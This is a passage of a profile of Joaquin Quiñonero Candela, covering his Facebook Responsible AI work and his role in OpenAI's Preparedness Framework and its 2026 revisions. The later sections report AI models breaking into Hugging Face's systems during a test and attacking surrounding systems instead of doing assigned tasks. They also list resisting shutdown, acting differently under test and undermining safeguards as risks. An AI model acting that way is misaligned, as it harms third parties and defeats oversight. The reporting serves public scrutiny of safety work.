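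Hao objects that the plan left the ranking system's aim unchanged and relied on a second system, a detector, to catch its mistakes. In a simplified example, the feed ranks each post by its predicted engagement multiplied by 1 − *p*, where *p* is the detector's estimate of the probability that the post is borderline. An ordinary post with a 4 percent chance of getting a response and a *p* of zero scores 0.04. An inflammatory rumour has a 12 percent chance of getting a response. If the detector recognises the rumour and sets *p* at 0.9, the rumour scores 0.012 and ranks below the ordinary post. If the rumour is of a new kind and the detector sets *p* at 0.05, it scores 0.114 and goes to the top.

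New kinds of harmful material are common. Hao points out that a model trained to recognise Holocaust denial can't immediately recognise denial of the genocide of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Myanmar. In 2021 the model could need thousands or even millions of new examples, and users could evade it by changing a few words. Schroepfer accepted that some harmful material would always get through. The damage it did would depend on what the ranking system promoted, and Quiñonero Candela's team had no mandate to change that.

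### His answers after the Capitol riot

In February 2021, a month after rioters stormed the US Capitol, Hao interviewed him for the last time. She asked what part Facebook had played in the riot and whether it changed the task of Responsible AI. After a long pause, he talked about his recent efforts to make the company's AI teams more diverse. When she repeated the question, he said he wasn't sure he had "an easy answer", and called it "an extremely difficult question to ask me".

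She then asked why his team hadn't looked at changing the ranking models to reduce misinformation and extremism. He said this was the job of other teams, and that it was "not feasible" for his own team "to study all those things ourselves". When she asked whether his team might take on the problem in future, he made no clear commitment, saying he agreed that this was "going to be the scope of these types of conversations".

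Quiñonero Candela's answer about other teams matched the company's. A Facebook spokesperson told Hao that the work was spread among teams who knew how ranking affected misinformation in their own part of the platform. Hao obtained a list of all the company's other projects on misinformation, hate speech and polarization, and reported that none of the teams had a mandate to change recommendations in ways that might limit misinformation. Both statements could be accurate, because a team can adjust its ranking model without being responsible for reducing misinformation. But a team whose pay depends on engagement has little reason to make an adjustment that lowers engagement unless required to. Facebook had created a dedicated team for bias, and Schroepfer had told Hao that this was the company's practice with important, poorly defined problems.

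Near the end of the hour, Quiñonero Candela said that people often unfairly blamed AI as "the culprit". He argued that people would post lies and hatred whether or not Facebook used AI, and that the material would still spread. He was right about that, since rumours are much older than news feeds, but it doesn't show that ranking has no effect on how far the material spreads or who sees it. Hao made roughly this point, telling him that he surely couldn't believe algorithms hadn't changed the problem. Quiñonero Candela replied that he didn't know, adding, "That's my honest answer. Honest to God. I don't know."

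Facebook already had some evidence on the question. In a 2016 presentation, the company researcher Monica Lee had written that "64% of all extremist group joins are due to our recommendation tools". The figure doesn't show how many of those people would have found the groups anyway, but it makes it hard to believe that the tools had no effect. The former AI researcher also told Hao that his team had tracked how users' opinions changed over time and found in "study after study" that models that maximised engagement increased polarization. Outsiders can't examine those studies, which makes them weaker evidence.

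It was therefore much more reasonable to be unsure about the size of the effect than about whether it existed. Quiñonero Candela may not have known about his colleagues' research, or he may have known more than he was willing to say with Facebook's communications director on the call.

Hao concluded that Quiñonero Candela's team had been set up to fail, but he did not say so himself. Part of her conclusion is well supported, because he confirmed that his team hadn't worked on ranking and misinformation, and the former employees described what happened to ideas that threatened growth. She also claimed that the team would have failed if it had tried. The treatment of Cox's task force makes that prediction plausible, but Responsible AI never tried. Rumman Chowdhury, an AI ethics specialist who read the team's documentation for Hao, made the narrower criticism that its work seemed "so oddly removed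 from Facebook as a product".

### After he left Facebook

He resigned in September 2021, six months after the article. According to MIT Media Lab's *Media Lab Perspectives* (2021), the notice for a talk on 28 October, he left for family reasons after "9.5 amazing years". The notice mentions no disagreement with Facebook. The talk was to cover lessons from his time at Microsoft and Facebook, including the "difficult ethical tradeoffs" that arise as AI becomes more powerful. The podcast In Reality described the theme of its April 2022 episode with him as moving from optimism to doubt and back. Such descriptions are weak evidence of what a guest believes, because organisers write them to attract an audience.

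He also returned to the subject with Hao, his best-known critic, in a live conversation called "Finding Solutions: Choice, Control, and Content Policies". Harvard's Belfer Center, where he was a fellow, hosted it, and EqualAI lists it among the materials for its episode.

He came closest to giving a new answer in writing in August 2022, when the Belfer Center published its *Technology Primer*, a guide to recommendation algorithms that he wrote with four others. Its summary refers to "mounting evidence" of harm from social media platforms, including "the amplification of misinformation and harmful content" and worsening mental health. Eighteen months earlier he had told Hao he didn't know whether algorithms had changed the problem at all.

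He put his name to that summary, so he probably accepted by then that recommendation algorithms can make misinformation worse. But it is not a retraction of what he told Hao. Five people wrote the guide, which covers an entire industry, and the summary does not discuss the Capitol riot or what his team at Facebook should have done. In July 2025, when OpenAI's interviewer asked how his career had led him there, he summed up his Facebook years as building the applied machine-learning team and mentioned fairness only in connection with LinkedIn.

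The guide is also hard to reconcile with "no zero-sum game". It describes recommendation systems as crucial for keeping users engaged, and warns that designing them around values such as well-being and factual accuracy "usually involves trade-offs and unforeseen consequences". The Belfer Center authors recommend combining government regulation, self-governance and external oversight, and want outside researchers to have more access to the platforms' data. If trustworthy AI were almost always profitable, companies would need less of this pressure, although some would still need it because they misjudge their long-term interests or don't know what harm they are doing.

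He seems never to have rejected the earlier claim outright. But his emphasis is different in the general 2026 statement at the top of his profile, where he writes that he cares about "doing what's right even when it's inconvenient".

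## What did he say about catastrophic risk at OpenAI?

Quiñonero Candela's fullest known statement on catastrophic risk is a few sentences long, and he made it after leaving OpenAI's Preparedness team. At the OpenAI recruiting event in July 2025, he named the three dangers the team studied, which were new bioweapons, AI-powered cyberattacks, and models that pursue their own objectives. He didn't say how likely or how close any of them was, and nobody asked him. He spent longer on the method, which he had loved. He said the team's question was whether you could design tests that gave "more like a quantitative assessment" of these dangers than people's impressions did.

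He gave this praise in retrospect, as head of recruiting, to an audience of thousands of possible applicants. He seems to have said little in public about these risks during the roughly nine months he ran the team. The documents OpenAI published in that period state the company's position, but he probably had a good deal of influence over them. When OpenAI advertised the post again, it described the job as leading the technical strategy and execution of its Preparedness Framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). The tests and rules from his time running the team are therefore the best check on his praise.

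His interviewer, Natalie Cone, said that outside specialists from the OpenAI Forum, the community she runs, had helped the team create test questions in narrow fields. She also said that all of the team's work was on the "critical path to releasing our products", which suggests that a slow test could delay a launch.

### What the o1 tests could show

In September 2024, about two months after he took over, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early model that reasons at length before it answers. The company had tested whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The scores are outdated because current models are far more capable, but they are a good test of his claim about measurement.

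Under the first version of the framework, a model was a "medium" risk if it gave meaningful help to experts, and a "high" risk if it gave such help to someone with only basic training. OpenAI rated o1-preview medium. It judged that the model could not do much for a novice, because making a weapon takes hands-on laboratory skills that a model can't replace. A high rating would have obliged the company to hold the model back until safeguards had reduced the risk.

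The direct way to check this is to watch people work in a laboratory. OpenAI was developing such a study with Los Alamos National Laboratory, but it released the model before the study had results and relied on three multiple-choice tests instead.

| What the test measured | o1-preview | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Finding mistakes in ordinary laboratory procedures | 81% | About 79%, with web access |
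| Practical knowledge that specialists rarely write down | 69% | Not published |
| Planning complicated DNA experiments | 39% | 60%, with specialist software |

A critique published the following month explained why these results weren't conclusive. A test must be clearly easier than helping a novice before failing it shows that a model can't help one. Similarly, someone who can't follow a recipe probably can't teach cooking, but someone who fails an exam on soufflés may still be able to teach a beginner to boil an egg.

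On laboratory procedures, o1-preview did about as well as the experts. Without an expert score for practical knowledge, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the model's 69 percent was poor or excellent. The model did clearly worse than experts at planning DNA experiments, but that test set a high bar because it was designed to measure whether AI could assist professional biologists. The model also had to answer without the software that the experts used. This last objection turned out to be weak, because the model's score did not clearly improve when the US AI Safety Institute gave it such software.

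The published evidence fitted either rating, so it does not show that o1-preview was dangerous. A test score can also look more precise than it is. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two other models of the time, scored 53 and 48 percent on the test of laboratory procedures, but 17 and 7 percent on another test of much the same skill.

This criticism still supports Quiñonero Candela's preference for numbers fairly well. The critic could find the gap in the argument only because OpenAI had published its tests and scores instead of relying on impressions. The critic also credited the Preparedness team with publishing more than other companies did.

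### The second Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published a new version of the framework on 15 April 2025, a day after he announced that he had left the team. A spokesperson told Obsolete that he had been "really closely involved" in preparing it. The document lists no authors, so his contribution is hard to identify.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which the company defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a capability closely if the danger from it is plausible, measurable, severe, not possible with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas met all five criteria, and each has two thresholds.

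| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can produce a threat from start to finish without a human |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important security flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without a human, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
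| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

In biology and cybersecurity, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before it releases a model rated High. For self-improvement, a High rating requires only tighter security. Models rated Critical need safeguards during development, and OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

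Staff run automated tests on a model, with warning scores they set in advance. They use a version that rarely refuses, because a determined attacker will look for ways around refusals. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study. A deep dive would address the main weakness of the o1 tests, but the group doesn't have to ask for one. OpenAI treats the results of any single round of tests as a lower limit on what people may eventually get a model to do.

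Even so, OpenAI describes the rating decision as a "holistic judgment" that takes into account the quality of the tests as well as the scores. Quiñonero Candela's contrast between measurement and vibes is therefore a little too simple, because under these rules people weigh the scores as evidence and decide the rating themselves.

When a model reaches a threshold, staff write a second report listing the ways it could cause severe harm, the safeguard against each, and the evidence that the safeguard works. OpenAI used to rerun the capability tests on the model with its safeguards in place, an approach it now calls "flawed". A model trained to refuse will score badly on these tests even if a clever prompt can still extract the answers.

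According to his own profile, he chaired the Safety Advisory Group, which can only make recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the group's members and chair, makes the final decision on each release, and can act without the group. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. If another company releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, that it says so publicly, and that it remains more protective than the competitor.

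In 2025, the framework's quantitative approach was least developed for the danger he considered the worst of his three. Bioweapons and cyberattacks have their own thresholds, but models with their own objectives, which he called "even worse", come up mostly in a list of areas that need more research. These include working for long periods without human direction, resisting shutdown, behaving differently under test, and undermining safeguards. OpenAI said it couldn't yet measure some of these capabilities rigorously, and that others mattered mainly because they could weaken its protection against the tracked dangers. If a model reaches a threshold in a tracked area, though, staff are supposed to report on safeguards against it acting on its own.

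OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, which had been in the first version. The company said persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm and many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. It kept its ban on using its products to manipulate political views.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said he was "overall happy" with the update but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". OpenAI had previously promised to test versions of its models that it had fine-tuned (trained further) to do better in risky fields such as bioengineering, to find out how much a skilled attacker could get from a model by doing the same. In the new version, OpenAI mentions fine-tuning only as an example of what testers should do if it is going to release a model's weights, the internal numbers needed to run or retrain it.

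Adler was right about "quietly", since the framework's list of 12 key changes doesn't mention this one. OpenAI doesn't appear to have answered him directly. The framework does contain a partial defence, that testing should match the access people will have and that allowing customers to fine-tune an existing model can trigger a new assessment. That makes sense as long as outsiders can't get the weights. Someone who stole them could fine-tune the model without permission, and the tests OpenAI had promised earlier would have given some idea of the result.

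### Leaving for an internship

In the LinkedIn post that announced his internship, Quiñonero Candela wrote that since becoming a manager in 2009 he had "got more and more disconnected from code and hands-on work". At the recruiting event, he said he had felt more and more like an impostor because he went to meetings and used jargon about things he had never built. Late in 2024, as Quiñonero Candela's time at Preparedness was ending, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, offered him a bigger leadership job, but he asked to be an intern instead.

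OpenAI's spokesperson gave a similar explanation, telling Obsolete that Quiñonero Candela was working on areas "he's really excited about" and would probably stay involved in preparedness in some way. The company had also reorganised its safety work, putting all governance under the Safety Advisory Group and dividing the rest of the Preparedness work among several teams.

These accounts agree, and nothing he has said suggests that he left in protest. The criticism was that outsiders learned from his own LinkedIn page, three weeks late, that the person responsible for catastrophic risk had changed jobs. OpenAI had not announced the change, just as it had not announced moving his predecessor, Aleksander Mądry. Obsolete placed both moves in a longer series of departures. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team on controlling AI smarter than humans, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken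 a backseat to shiny products".

Quiñonero Candela's wish to write code again may explain why he left, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI failed to say who was now in charge. The timing made that silence look worse. A few days earlier, the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. The spokesperson said such descriptions weren't "very fair" and that the company's practices were still rigorous. On the day of the LinkedIn post, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model.

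OpenAI later hired Dylan Scandinaro to lead Preparedness. By August 2026, separate leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement were reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this. Both sides agreed that senior staff in each field were now responsible for the work, and disagreed largely about whether they were still a team.

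### The rules in late 2026

The April 2025 Preparedness Framework still appears to contain OpenAI's basic rules as of early December 2026, though the company has added to it and is rewriting it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its obligations under Californian and European law. When OpenAI announced that second document, it said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

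Two events in the summer of 2026 led OpenAI to rewrite the framework. An unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and another model, Astra, looked as if it might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI announced the rewrite on 18 August, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also described new rules for training, including stronger isolation from the internet and automatic monitoring of what models do. The company estimated that the monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covered.

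On 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated Astra Critical in *Path to Astra*, the first model to get that rating, and judged its safeguards good enough for release. In 2025, the company had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, and had said it would halt development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. It paused some of Astra's training but continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. Whether that counts as the promised halt is debatable, because the 2025 text left the Critical safeguards to be worked out later.

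The rules for training were still changing in the autumn. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, argues that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it. It says a framework to codify this requirement is in preparation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out separate protections for research, use by staff and public release.

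Astra is also a newer test of Quiñonero Candela's faith in measurement. The model scored 100 percent on a public benchmark for exploiting known software flaws. A perfect score doesn't show how much further a model can go, and OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws. It also had experts try the model on a well-defended browser and operating system, and Astra broke into both. The rating was based on both benchmarks and expert judgement, and the evidence was much more direct than that from three multiple-choice tests.

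OpenAI had also begun to measure the danger he called "even worse". It gave models extremely hard hacking exercises and checked whether they would attack the surrounding computer systems instead of solving the task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56 percent of the tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. That is encouraging, but a model may behave better when it recognises a test, a problem that the 2025 framework had left for further research.

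The idea for this test came from the Hugging Face break-in, which happened while AI agents were taking one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests. Measuring a dangerous capability means letting a model use it, and in this case doing so caused harm.

### The people who build it

At the recruiting event, Cone asked Quiñonero Candela why it mattered for staff to share OpenAI's mission. His answer emphasized people more than rules. He said there is "no blueprint" for building this technology or deploying it responsibly, so a company of people who act on their own initiative depends on its culture, which he described as what they do "when you're not looking". He then told a story about Yo-Yo Ma, whose trust in an AI would depend on who had built it.

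He had been interested in the idea before. An earlier conversation between him and Pascale Fung, an AI researcher at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, was titled "Responsible AI Is Primarily A Human Question". The title alone is weak evidence of what either of them argued, and it is unclear from it which humans they meant. When he talked about fairness in 2020, he didn't want the builders to settle the hard questions alone, whereas in the Yo-Yo Ma story the builders are the people who matter.

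Tests are needed to find out whether a model can help a novice make a weapon, however good the values of the people at the company are. But his point applies well to the last stage of OpenAI's process, where a few people weigh the results and one of them decides. Outsiders would have had trouble finding out who those people were. The framework he helped prepare doesn't name the members of the Safety Advisory Group, and a former employee told Obsolete that even inside OpenAI it was hard to tell what the company had promised on safety or "who was working on it".
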